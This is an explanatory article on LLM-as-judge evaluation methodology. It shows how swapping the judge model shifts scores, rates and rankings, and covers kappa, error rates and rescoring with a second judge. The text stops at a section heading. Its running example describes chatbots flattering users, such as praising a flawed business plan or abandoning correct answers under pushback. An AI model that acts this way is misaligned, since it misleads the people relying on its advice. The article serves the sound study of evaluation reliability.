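# How the choice of language model changes LLM-based evaluation results, and why to test on fresh data

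## The models inside an LLM-based evaluation

An LLM-based evaluation is a test of an AI system in which large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do work that people would otherwise do. Usually an LLM marks the answers, and in many newer tests one also writes the questions and plays the person asking them. The method is cheap and fast, and it can be used for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a piece of advice was sound. However, changing the model that marks the answers can change the result, even when the answers stay the same. A system that saw the test questions in training can also score well without having the ability the evaluator wanted to measure.

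### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot flatters its users, for example by praising a weak business plan or giving up a correct answer as soon as the user objects. The chatbot is the target model, the one whose behaviour the evaluator measures.

The evaluator describes a behaviour, such as flattery, in a paragraph or two and gives the description to a scenario writer, a language model that drafts test situations. One situation might involve a man who plans to put his savings into a café, has left the rent out of his budget and wants an opinion. Another model, the simulated user, plays the man. It sends the opening message to the target, the model being tested, and responds to its replies in character for perhaps five turns. A judge model then scores the flattery in the transcript from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme). After a hundred scenarios,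 the evaluator condenses the scores into one figure, for instance that the target flattered its user in 30% of conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool with this layout that counts a behaviour as present when the score is 7 or higher.

One language model can fill all the roles, or each role can have its own. The model in a role is called its backbone. The judging framework is everything else around the judge: the prompt, the rubric that explains what deserves which score, the scale, the parser (a small program that extracts the verdict from the judge's reply) and the rule for combining many scores into one result. An evaluator can keep the framework fixed and swap only the backbone.

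Researchers use that separation to find out where a difference in results comes from. One experiment in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judge models, kept the prompt of an existing judge and changed only the underlying model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) also varied the prompt and the rating scale. They combined three levels of prompt detail, four rating scales and ten models into 120 judge designs, and had every design rate the same sentences for sentiment and toxicity. A parser then converted all the scores to a common scale from 1 to 7. When two of these designs differ only in their backbone, the gap between their scores can be attributed to the model. Someone who reports only "we used GPT-5.5 as the judge" has named the backbone but not specified the rest of the judge's design.

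### Scores, passes and choices

The judge in the flattery example returns a score. Other judges return a pass or a fail. For example, in a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave each judge a question, a proposed answer and the verified answer, and asked for "true" or "false". In a third format, pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

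Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of targets. Six targets make 15 pairs for every question, and thirty make 435. Scoring answers singly avoids this growth but may miss fine differences. The researchers also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise choices if the judge model changes.

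Scores convert easily into the other formats. Comparing two scores gives a pairwise choice, and a cut-off such as "7 or more counts as flattery" gives a pass or a fail. A cut-off also turns a set of scores into a rate, which is easier to grasp than an average of 5.3, but it can magnify small differences between judges.

An invented case shows how. Two targets, P and Q, each go through 100 conversations, and judge A scores the transcripts. Judge B reads the same transcripts and gives every one of them exactly one point less. (Judge A gave no transcript a 1, so there is always room below.)

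| Target | Judge A: 6 or less | Judge A: exactly 7 | Judge A: 8 or more | Flattery rate, judge A | Flattery rate, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 18 | 12 | 30% | 12% |
| Q | 76 | 4 | 20 | 24% | 20% |

With judge B, only the transcripts in the "8 or more" column still reach 7. P's rate falls by more than half, although the judges never differ by more than a point on any transcript. Q loses just four cases, because few of its transcripts scored right at the cut-off. The change of judge is a level shift in average scores, since both targets drop by one point and keep their order. But it is a rank change in rates, since P is the worse flatterer under judge A and Q is under judge B. How far a rate moves depends on how many transcripts lie just above the cut-off. The rate alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to publish the whole distribution of scores next to it.

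The effect also occurs with real judges, though they seldom differ so evenly. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot advice, the judge models GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 scored the same items from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a failure. Their scores were within one step of each other on 93% of items. Yet GPT-4.1 scored 30.9% of items as failures and Kimi-K2 only 20.4%, so GPT-4.1 reported about 50% more failures. Agreement within one step is also a loose standard, since 10 of the 16 possible pairs of scores on a four-step scale meet it.

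### How to measure agreement

An evaluator checks whether a judge is reliable by comparing its verdicts with those of people, or of another judge, on the same items. The right measure for this comparison depends on the kind of verdict and on what the evaluator wants to claim.

For scores, a common choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two graders place the items. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Say a person scores five transcripts 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and a judge gives them 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The order is the same, so the correlation is a perfect 1. With a cut-off at 7, however, the person flags two transcripts and the judge flags one. Where there are no ties, the formula is

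r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If the judge had put two neighbouring transcripts the wrong way round, Σd² would be 2 and r would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The best judge model in Gupta and colleagues' tests reached 0.86 against human scores on 40 transcripts. A figure like that supports the claim that a judge can tell worse conversations from better ones. It says little about whether a rate of 30% is right, because a level shift leaves the correlation untouched.

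For pass-or-fail verdicts the obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It makes a judge look good whenever one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose people find flattery in 10 of 100 transcripts. A judge that passes everything agrees with them on 90. Cohen's kappa allows for this. In the notation of *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors by models that interpret remote-sensing images, it is

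κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.90 and kappa is 0. Now take a judge that flags 10 transcripts, 4 of them the same ones that people flagged. It agrees with people on those 4 and on 84 of the others, 88 in all, which is fewer than the judge that passed everything. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. That is a poor result, but it does show that the judge picked up something.

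Gaps of this size between raw agreement and kappa are common. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that decide whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. On one group of 3,232 cases, they agreed 82.3% of the time, but kappa was 0.35. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and kappa was at least 33.8 points below raw agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Kappa also varies between judges. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models graded chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, criterion by criterion. Their kappas against the consensus of human raters were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

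Kappa has its own flaw, which is that when the behaviour is rare, a single transcript can decide whether the judge looks excellent or mediocre. If people and the judge each flag 2 transcripts in 100, kappa is 1 when they flag the same two, 0.49 when they share only one, and slightly below zero when they share none. Raw agreement falls only from 100% to 98% and 96%. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures, which is sensible in safety testing, where bad behaviour is often uncommon.

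*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises a different objection to kappa. Kappa treats two graders as equals and measures how consistently they label, but someone choosing a judge wants to know how often it is right. If trustworthy human labels exist, error rates measure this directly. The false-pass rate is the share of truly bad transcripts that the judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of truly good ones that it fails. The judge with a kappa of 0.33 missed 6 of the 10 flattering transcripts, a false-pass rate of 60%, and failed 6 of the 90 honest ones, a false-fail rate of 6.7%. It flagged ten transcripts, as many as people did, so its overall flattery rate would have been exactly right even though six of those ten were honest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of bad and good transcripts judged correctly, here 40% and 93.3%, which gives 66.7%. The judge that passes everything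 gets 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff add leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes, to measure the direction of those errors. In the example, 6 of the 12 errors are wrong passes, so leniency is 50%. Leniency does not measure how many errors a judge makes. A judge whose only mistake in a thousand verdicts is a wrong pass has a leniency of 100%.

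### Where LLM judges came from, and how often anyone checks them

Grading with language models took its present form in 2023. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, which is of little use for open-ended chat, and human graders were slow and expensive. The team behind the chatbot Vicuna reported in a blog post that they had tried a language model as the grader. Zheng and colleagues, who included people from that team, then tested the idea systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and set up Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

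For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers of six models. With ties excluded, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result made LLM judges respectable. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random choice would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Putting those chance levels in the kappa formula turns GPT-4's 85% into 0.70 and its 66% into 0.49. Excluding ties also removed more than a third of the votes, presumably the hardest ones. GPT-4 still matched people about as well as people matched each other. But this was shown only for one judge model and for helpfulness in chat, and Zheng and colleagues said they had largely neglected safety.

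Many later evaluators adopted the method without repeating the check, though it is not clear exactly how many. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies with an LLM judge validate it against human judgment. They cite *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. It found that 254 of the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common generation tasks, or 7.6%, compared an LLM judge with people. But many of the 3,334 used no LLM judge. Machine translation supplied about a quarter of them, and only 31 translation papers used a judge. The share among papers with a judge must therefore be higher than 7.6%. Of the 433 papers that ran both an LLM judge and a human evaluation, 254 (58.7%) compared the two, and the other 179 reported no comparison.

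The survey used language models to read the papers. On a sample of 110 papers that people also read, its final labels matched the human ones 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge. In papers that compared the judge with people, the average correlations ranged from 0.35 for fluency to as much as 0.71 for overall quality, so it matters whether a judge has been checked against people.

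In a separate count of research on long-form text, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that half of the papers its annotators read by hand used LLM judges. At EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, the share of papers that used both a judge and human raters on the same qualities, which allows the judge to be checked, rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

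An unchecked judge threatens what *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test claims to measure. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring. It also found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, which brings a risk of contamination because the target may have seen the items, or close variants, before the test. One of its recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. A flattery rate of 30% breaks that rule if another judge would have made it 12%, because the score then reflects the judge as well as the target's behaviour. A high mark in mathematics also breaks it if the target learned the answers in training, because the score then reflects earlier exposure to the test rather than ability.

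## Rerun the evaluation with a different judge model

An evaluator who has measured a flattery rate of 30% can check how much that figure depends on the judge by having a second model grade the same conversations. This takes much less compute than a new evaluation because it reuses the targets' responses. The second run shows how much the rate changes, whether the target models rank in the same order, and which verdicts differ. Determining which judge is right requires human labels.

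### How to swap the judge

The evaluator first saves every transcript so that both judges read the same text. If the target answered again, its answers would differ, and nobody could tell whether a change in score came from the judge or the answers. The evaluator also keeps the judging framework the same, including the cut-off.

The question put to the judge also has to stay the same, because changing it can reverse a ranking even when the judge model doesn't change. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models imitate human users, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. On one set of real chats, GPT-4o's imitations scored 0.55 for similarity to the real user, and Claude Sonnet 4's scored 0.45. In another test, the same judge read pairs of conversations, one real and one imitated, and picked the one with the more human-sounding user. Claude Sonnet 4's imitations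 won 65% of these comparisons and GPT-4o's won 50%, counting a tie as half a win.

Some verdicts may go missing when the judge is swapped, because a judge refuses to score an item or replies in a form the parser cannot read. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors based on published case studies of pupils, the safety filter of the Gemini model writing the rubrics blocked one of the 518 cases, probably because it combined a young child, a disability and severe distress. One case in 518 hardly matters, but a safety evaluation may consist almost entirely of material that could trigger such a filter. The evaluator should compare the judges only on items that both scored, and report how many items each one lost.

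It also helps to run the first judge twice. Judges don't always repeat their verdicts, so some of the changes after a swap would have happened anyway. As a rough indication of how many, 2.0% of the verdicts on graded answers changed when Vaugrante and Hagendorff lowered their judges' reasoning effort, which made no significant difference to accuracy.

Suppose the two judges read the same 100 conversations with one target. The new judge flags 14 that the old one passed, and passes 6 that the old one flagged. The share of flipped verdicts is (14 + 6)/100, or 20%. The level shift is (14 − 6)/100, so the flattery rate rises by 8 percentage points. If ten verdicts had flipped in each direction, the rate would not have changed, and a reader who saw only the rate would conclude that the judges agreed.

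A shift of 8 points on 100 conversations may still be luck. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model on the same items with McNemar's exact test, which works equally well for comparing two judges. The test ignores the items on which the judges agree and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the 20 flipped verdicts at least as unevenly as 14 to 6. That probability is 12%, which is too high to conclude that the new judge would flag more in another hundred conversations. A split of 140 to 60 in a thousand conversations would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

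For the order of the targets, what counts is the difference between their level shifts. If target P leads target Q under the old judge, the lead under the new one is

new lead = old lead + (shift of P − shift of Q).

In the invented case of the two flatterers, P's rate was 6 points higher than Q's under judge A. Switching to judge B lowered P's rate by 18 points and Q's by 4, so P's lead became 6 − 18 + 4 = −8 points, making Q the worse flatterer. If both rates had fallen by 18 points, P would still have led by 6. Even a large shift therefore preserves a ranking if it is equal for all targets, but a small unequal shift can reverse the order of two targets whose rates are close.

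Spearman's correlation between the two rankings summarises the changes when there are many targets, but with only three or four it is clearer to list the pairs that changed places. Rescoring a subset of the cases can save money, because the judge can be the most expensive part of a run. In Hathidara and colleagues' tests, the judge used more tokens than the simulated user and the assistant. *TutorCaseBench* rescored only a quarter of its student cases for every target, using a subset that included every type of difficulty.

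### Ten judges on the same material

Vaugrante and Hagendorff used ten models in turn as the judge, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. To get sentences with human scores for the rating tasks, they had Grok 4.1 write 600 sentences for sentiment and 600 for toxicity, which people rated from 1 to 7. They set some aside as prompt examples, which left 501 sentiment sentences with ten human ratings each and 521 toxicity sentences with fifteen each. People agreed more about sentiment than about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for scores and for more than two raters, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity.

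Most judges came close to the human averages. Over the 120 designs for each task, the average score was off by 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, and the worst design was off by 0.76. Errors on single sentences were larger, typically 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity, but they partly cancelled out in the averages. When only the model changed, the average score moved by 0.08 points for sentiment and 0.15 for toxicity, with largest shifts of 0.39 and 0.53. These shifts are small on a scale from 1 to 7, but the researchers set no cut-off, so the effect on a rate, such as the share of sentences rated toxic, is unknown.

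The grading task used 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers for the judges to check. Combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs. Their mean accuracy was 96.5%, and the lowest was 92.7%.

The errors, however, went in different directions. Each model gave 3,600 verdicts, 600 in each of its six designs. The published error counts and leniency figures show how many were wrong passes and how many were wrong fails, and the difference between the two gives each judge's effect on the measured pass rate:

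| Judge model | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Effect on pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97.2% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 86.8% | 105 | 16 | +2.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 77.2% | 71 | 21 | +1.4 points |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 43.2% | 32 | 42 | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 41.1% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra are 56.1 points apart in leniency, the largest gap in the study. Because both judges made few errors, their pass rates differ by only 6.4 points, but that is enough to matter when two leading models are three points apart. Gpt-oss 120b and GPT-5.6 Terra have nearly the same leniency, yet GPT-5.6 Terra made more than twice as many mistakes.

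Flipped verdicts were concentrated in a few items. The researchers called 47 of the 600 items ambiguous because fewer than 90% of the designs agreed on them. Two designs that differed only in their model disagreed on 4.1% of all items (about 25 of 600) but on 36.5% of the ambiguous ones (about 17 of 47). An evaluator can read 25 disputed answers in an afternoon.

The accuracy figures are less trustworthy than the figures on disagreement, because most of the labels came from the judges' own verdicts. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. The researchers treated the majority verdict on these 553 items as the truth, so every judge was counted as right on the first group and the average judge scored at least 90% on the second. Mean accuracy would therefore have been about 90% even if every verdict on the remaining 47 ambiguous items had been wrong. A person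 settled the labels for only those 47 items, and mean accuracy on them was 64.4%. That isn't a fair estimate of general accuracy either, because they were the hardest items. The 96.5% accuracy figure mainly measures how often a judge agrees with the other judges, and a mistake shared by nearly all of them would count as correct.

The same problem affects the finding that detailed prompts make judges stricter. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and the number of errors rose from 406 to 475. But the longest prompt also included instructions to check the reasoning behind an answer and to fail it for a single critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. If a judge followed these instructions and failed a correct answer for its faulty derivation, the study counted the verdict as an error whenever most of the other designs passed that answer.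 So the prompt may have changed the standard rather than how strictly the judges applied it, which is another reason to keep the prompt fixed when changing the judge model.

### Does the model matter more than the prompt and the scale?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call model identity the "dominant source of variance" in both kinds of task. Their figures support this for grading, but only partly for the ratings. The table gives the average effect of changing one design choice while keeping the others fixed. The first five rows are in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

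| Outcome | Model | Prompt detail | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment score | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average toxicity score | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Average toxicity score, without the −3 to 3 scale | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Error per sentence, sentiment | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Error per sentence, toxicity | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Grading: share of verdicts flipped | 4.1% | 2.5% | – |
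| Grading: change in leniency (percentage points) | 23.2 | 18.1 | – |

In the toxicity ratings, changing the scale alone moved the average by up to 0.93 points, more than changing the model did. Most of this effect came from the scale from −3 to 3. The researchers suspect that judges read its zero as "neutral". That makes sense for sentiment, because a sentence can be positive, negative or neither. Toxicity has no opposite, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3, and a judge that gives it a 0 has placed it halfway up the scale. Without this scale, the effect of scale choice drops to 0.07 points, and the choice of model has the larger effect.

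The choice of model never has the largest effect on the error for single sentences. In grading, prompt detail changed leniency by 43.3 points on the 124 items where almost all the designs agreed, compared with 38.4 points for the model.

The researchers also looked at whether each judge scores higher or lower than people do. They report that changing the model reversed the direction of this bias in 83% of cases on both tasks, compared with 40% and 53% for the scale and 38% and 45% for prompt detail. They describe these figures as shares of pairs of designs, but 83% is too high for that. Ten judges can at most split five against five, which makes 25 opposed pairs out of 45, or 56%. The figures do fit the share of groups that contain at least one opposed pair, in which case 83% is 10 of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. A group of ten models has many more chances to contain an opposed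 pair than a group of four scales or three prompts, so the comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect for the model. Each model also tended to err in the same direction on both tasks, which is better evidence that the choice of model affects the direction of the bias.

The claim therefore holds well for grading, and for average ratings once the unsuitable scale is removed. An evaluator can avoid a bad scale by thinking about what its midpoint means, but has no similar way to avoid the influence of the model. The evaluator also can't pick the best judge from a league table, because a model's rank can change with the design. GLM-5.3 agreed best with people in four of the twelve toxicity designs and came ninth of ten in two others.

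One model wrote all 600 graded answers, so the study cannot show whether a new judge would rank target models differently, which would require answers from several targets.

### When the order of the targets survives

The rankings in *TutorCaseBench* barely changed with a different judge model. Each item is a short dialogue that ends with a pupil refusing to work, withdrawing or becoming upset. The model being tested writes the tutor's next reply or a plan for the coming weeks. The judge checks this response against two or three yes-or-no criteria drawn from what helped the pupil in the published case, and the response succeeds if it meets at least one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the success rates of 11 tested models ranged from 31.7% for Llama 4 Maverick to 55.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

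The researchers then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score 4,323 of the replies with the same rubrics and prompt. The rank correlation between any two of the three judges was 0.96 or 0.97. For 11 targets without ties, Spearman's formula becomes r = 1 − Σd²/220, so 0.96 means that Σd² is 8, as it would be if four separate pairs of neighbours swapped places. All three judges were also among the targets, so self-preference could have affected the rankings.

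Even with a correlation of 0.96, the winner could change. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by only 1.1 points in the main results, and those two could be one of the four pairs. The paper doesn't give each judge's success rates either, so the judges may have agreed on the order and still differed by ten points on how good the tutors are.

Oh and colleagues got a more mixed result with a test of personal assistants. The target sees several people's photos, voice recordings and descriptions, and has to answer a question about one person. In 391 of the 750 items, that person is among those shown and the question has an answer. In the other 359, the person is missing and the target should say that it cannot tell. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers to the first group, while a program searched the replies to the second for phrases such as "I can't decide".

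When GPT-5.6-sol replaced GPT-5.4-mini, most of the 11 targets scored lower on the answerable questions. The rank correlation was 0.66, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.63. A correlation of 0.66 is equivalent to every target moving by about 2.6 places, which is a large shift in a ranking of 11.

The headline measure of the test, which the researchers call calibrated accuracy, looked much more stable, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. It is the share of all 750 items that the target handled correctly:

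calibrated accuracy = (391 × share right on answerable items + 359 × share right on unanswerable items) / 750.

The second term comes from the keyword search, so it is the same for every judge. If switching judges lowers a target's answerable score by 10 points, calibrated accuracy drops by only 5.2. The share of correct refusals also varied more between targets than the scores on answerable questions did, ranging from 4.5% to 40.1% in the final results. Much of the 0.91 correlation therefore comes from comparing the keyword counts with themselves. The researchers conclude that the ranking is reasonably robust to the choice of judge, which is true for calibrated accuracy but not for the part that a judge scored.

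Hathidara and colleagues found the largest shifts in score levels. They kept GPT-4o as the simulated user and had several models judge it. Its score for similarity to the real user ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score. When they repeated whole runs with the same judge, the standard deviation of this score never exceeded 0.016. On a yes-or-no rubric for human-like behaviour, GPT-4o and GPT-5 passed 96% to 98% of the imitations, while the other judges passed 79% to 82%.

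The paper warns that changing the judge can also change how models rank. Its judge comparison does not demonstrate this, because it has only one target, but its pairwise test of the imitation against a real human shows something close to a rank change. GPT-5 and GPT-4o clearly preferred the imitation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference or preferred the human. Depending on the judge, an evaluator could report that GPT-4o sounds more human than people do, or that it does not.

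The pairwise measure was the most volatile of the three in this experiment, which also counts against the expectation of Zheng and colleagues that pairwise choices would be steadier than scores when the judge changes. One target on one dataset isn't enough to overturn the general rule, but it is a reason to try a different judge even when the judge compares answers instead of scoring them.

To make scores from different judges comparable, Hathidara and colleagues suggest control runs in which the judge compares a conversation with itself. In the pairwise test, a fair judge should then choose each side half the time. As a check for bias this is cheap and sensible. The paper goes further and uses the controls to rescale the pairwise score:

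calibrated score = (raw score − imitation control) / (human control − imitation control),

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The trouble is that both controls should be close to 0.5, so the better the judge, the closer the denominator comes to zero. With controls of 0.50 and 0.49, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 1 and a raw score of 0.49 becomes 0. An evaluator should report the controls next to the raw scores and leave the scores alone.

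### Why some rankings hold and others do not

| What the judges scored | Targets | Kappa between judges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors' replies | 11 | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Assistants' answers to answerable questions | 11 | 0.61 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Assistants, calibrated accuracy | 11 | – | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Imitations of human users | 1 | – | – |

The first two rows are surprisingly similar except in the last column. Both tests had 11 targets and about 390 scored replies per target, and the judges agreed about equally well on single items. (The kappas in the second row are for GPT-5.6-sol, one per target.) Agreement on single items evidently does not predict whether a ranking will hold with a different judge.

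The tutoring test shows that a ranking can stay nearly the same even when two judges disagree on many individual replies. If both judges passed about 47% of the replies, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the rescored sample, a kappa of 0.75 means that they disagreed on about 12% of them. The order of the targets hardly changed, so the disagreements must have been spread fairly evenly across the targets or have cancelled out within each one.

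The disagreement was less even across the assistants. Raw agreement between GPT-5.6-sol and the original judge ranged from 80.6% to 92.1% depending on the target, so between 8% and 19% of verdicts flipped. GPT-5.6-sol was also stricter for most targets, which suggests that many flips lowered the score. When some targets lose more points than others, targets with close scores can change places. Near-ties may have been common, since the final results include several versions of the same model with almost identical scores, such as 34.0%, 33.5% and 34.0% for one model before and after two rounds of extra training. The judge comparison used an earlier set of models, though, so it may not have contained the same near-ties.

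The subjectivity of the task also matters, but less directly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the model moved toxicity scores about twice as much as sentiment scores, and people also disagreed more about toxicity. More subjective material thus produces larger shifts and more flips, but whether the ranking changes depends on how those flips are distributed among the systems being compared. What counts as good tutoring is surely more debatable than whether an assistant gave the right fact about a person, yet the tutoring ranking was the stable one.

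The rubric is a plausible reason. In one tutoring case, a pupil refuses to present her work because she believes it is wrong. According to the published case, the tutor should check that the work is correct before she presents it. A judge can look for that check in the reply without having a view on good teaching. The rubric for human-like users also required a yes or no, but on style, behaviour and tone in general, and its pass rate depended heavily on the judge. A yes-or-no format evidently doesn't prevent this if the criterion leaves room for taste.

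None of these studies varied the rubric while holding the targets and judges fixed, so this explanation rests on comparing different experiments. The effect of the gaps between targets, in contrast, follows from arithmetic. An evaluator can use it by comparing one target's lead over the next with the largest difference in level shift between any two targets. If the lead is smaller, reporting a tie is safest.

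### Rates of harmful answers

In safety evaluations the result is often a rate, for instance the share of answers that would help someone do harm. A judge affects this figure through its false-pass rate (the harmful answers it misses) and its false-fail rate (the harmless answers it flags). If h is the true share of harmful answers, then

measured rate = false-fail rate + h × (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate).

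In an invented example, two target models give harmful answers 2% and 4% of the time, and two judges each miss 10% of the harmful answers. Judge A wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and judge B wrongly flags 4%.

| Target | True rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer target | 2% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Less safe target | 4% | 4.6% | 7.4% |

Judge B correctly labels 96% of harmless answers, but the harmful-answer rate it reports for the safer target is still almost three times the true rate. When harmful answers are rare, even a few false alarms per hundred harmless answers can outnumber the real cases. Judge B also understates the difference between the targets. The second target gives harmful answers twice as often as the first, but the rate judge B reports for it is only 30% higher.

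The order stays correct here because each judge makes the same kinds of error on both targets. Suppose instead that the safer target explains its refusals at length and judge B mistakes some of these explanations for harmful content. If B flags 4% of this target's harmless answers and only 1% of the other's, the measured rates are 5.7% and 4.6%, and the safer target looks worse.

Real judges differ this much, as GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 did on the chatbot advice in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2025 position paper by Tim Beyer and colleagues, *LLM-safety evaluations lack robustness*, for the finding that inconsistent choices of evaluator are enough to make different papers' results incomparable. They also cite Anna Bavaresco and colleagues' 2025 comparison of LLM judges with people on 20 language tasks as evidence that LLM judges do worse on toxicity and safety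 than on tasks such as checking mathematical reasoning.

In their own toxicity ratings, Qwen 3.8 27B was the furthest of the ten models from the human scores, and its average was off by more than 0.2 points in 75% of its designs. Dropping the −3 to 3 scale reduced the error for most other models, but not for this one. An evaluator who happened to choose it would have had a biased judge, and better prompts and scales would have done little to correct the bias. However, the results do not cover the worst material, because the researchers left out the most toxic sentences to protect the human raters. Rating a sentence's offensiveness is also a different task from deciding whether an answer gives practical help with something dangerous.

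The study includes two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, which are older tools that safety researchers have used in place of an LLM judge. On a scale from 1 to 7, their scores were 1.03 and 0.82 points below people's, while the LLM judges were off by 0.16 on average. Replacing a classifier with an LLM judge can therefore change a result more than replacing one LLM judge with another. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers converted the classifiers' output, the probability that a text is toxic, directly to the 1 to 7 scale, which treats that probability as a measure of how toxic the text is.

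A published rate of harmful answers is hard to interpret unless the paper names the judge and reports the rate a second judge found on the same answers. Anyone comparing a new model with a figure from an older paper should ask for the old transcripts and score both sets with the same judge. Otherwise, a drop from 6% to 3% may be due entirely to the change of judge.

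## Find out why two judge models disagree

An evaluator can usually find out why two judges disagree by looking at the verdicts that flip when one replaces the other. The remedy depends on the cause. Moving the cut-off can correct a judge that scores everything a point too low, but it won't help a judge that cannot follow the answers. Several causes can act at once, so an evaluator should test for each separately. Comparing the score distributions is a good first test because it needs no new model calls.

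### The judges use the scale differently

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, using the same prompt. Each original problem had one solution written by an expert and nine written by language models, of which four were correct and five were wrong. OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used most of the scale. The scores of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba clustered near 10, especially those of the larger one, Qwen3-235B. This ceiling effect loses information, because the scores can't distinguish a good solution from a mediocre one if both get a 10.

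The ceiling harmed the ranking less than one might expect. A correct solution scored higher than a wrong one 71.4% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and 69.5% of the time with Qwen3-235B, counting ties as half. This is likely partly because each model graded every solution 64 times. Two solutions that would tie at 10 in a single grading can average 9.6 and 9.8 over many. An evaluator who runs the judge only once doesn't get this benefit.

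Scores bunched near the top of the scale distort a pass rate more than a ranking. Half of the solutions to each problem were wrong, so a judge that scores most solutions near 10 must be giving many wrong ones high scores. With a pass mark of 7, that judge would report a much higher success rate than one that uses the whole scale.

To test for this cause, the evaluator can plot both judges' scores and then move one judge's cut-off until both flag the same number of items. In the invented flattery case, the two judges gave different verdicts on 18 of target P's transcripts. If B's cut-off drops from 7 to 6, B flags the same 30 transcripts as A, so the judges disagreed only about the scale. If many verdicts still differ after this step, the judges rank the transcripts differently, and the disagreement has another cause. The step may be impossible when many items share the top score, because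 no cut-off can separate them.

The prompt also affects how a judge uses the scale, but it seems to affect the ranking less. When Son and colleagues tried two other grading prompts, one with a scale from 0 to 7 and one with a correct-or-incorrect verdict, the rank correlations between prompts were 0.91 to 0.96. They published this check only for the GPT-OSS judges, which had shown no ceiling effect.

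### One judge cannot follow the answers

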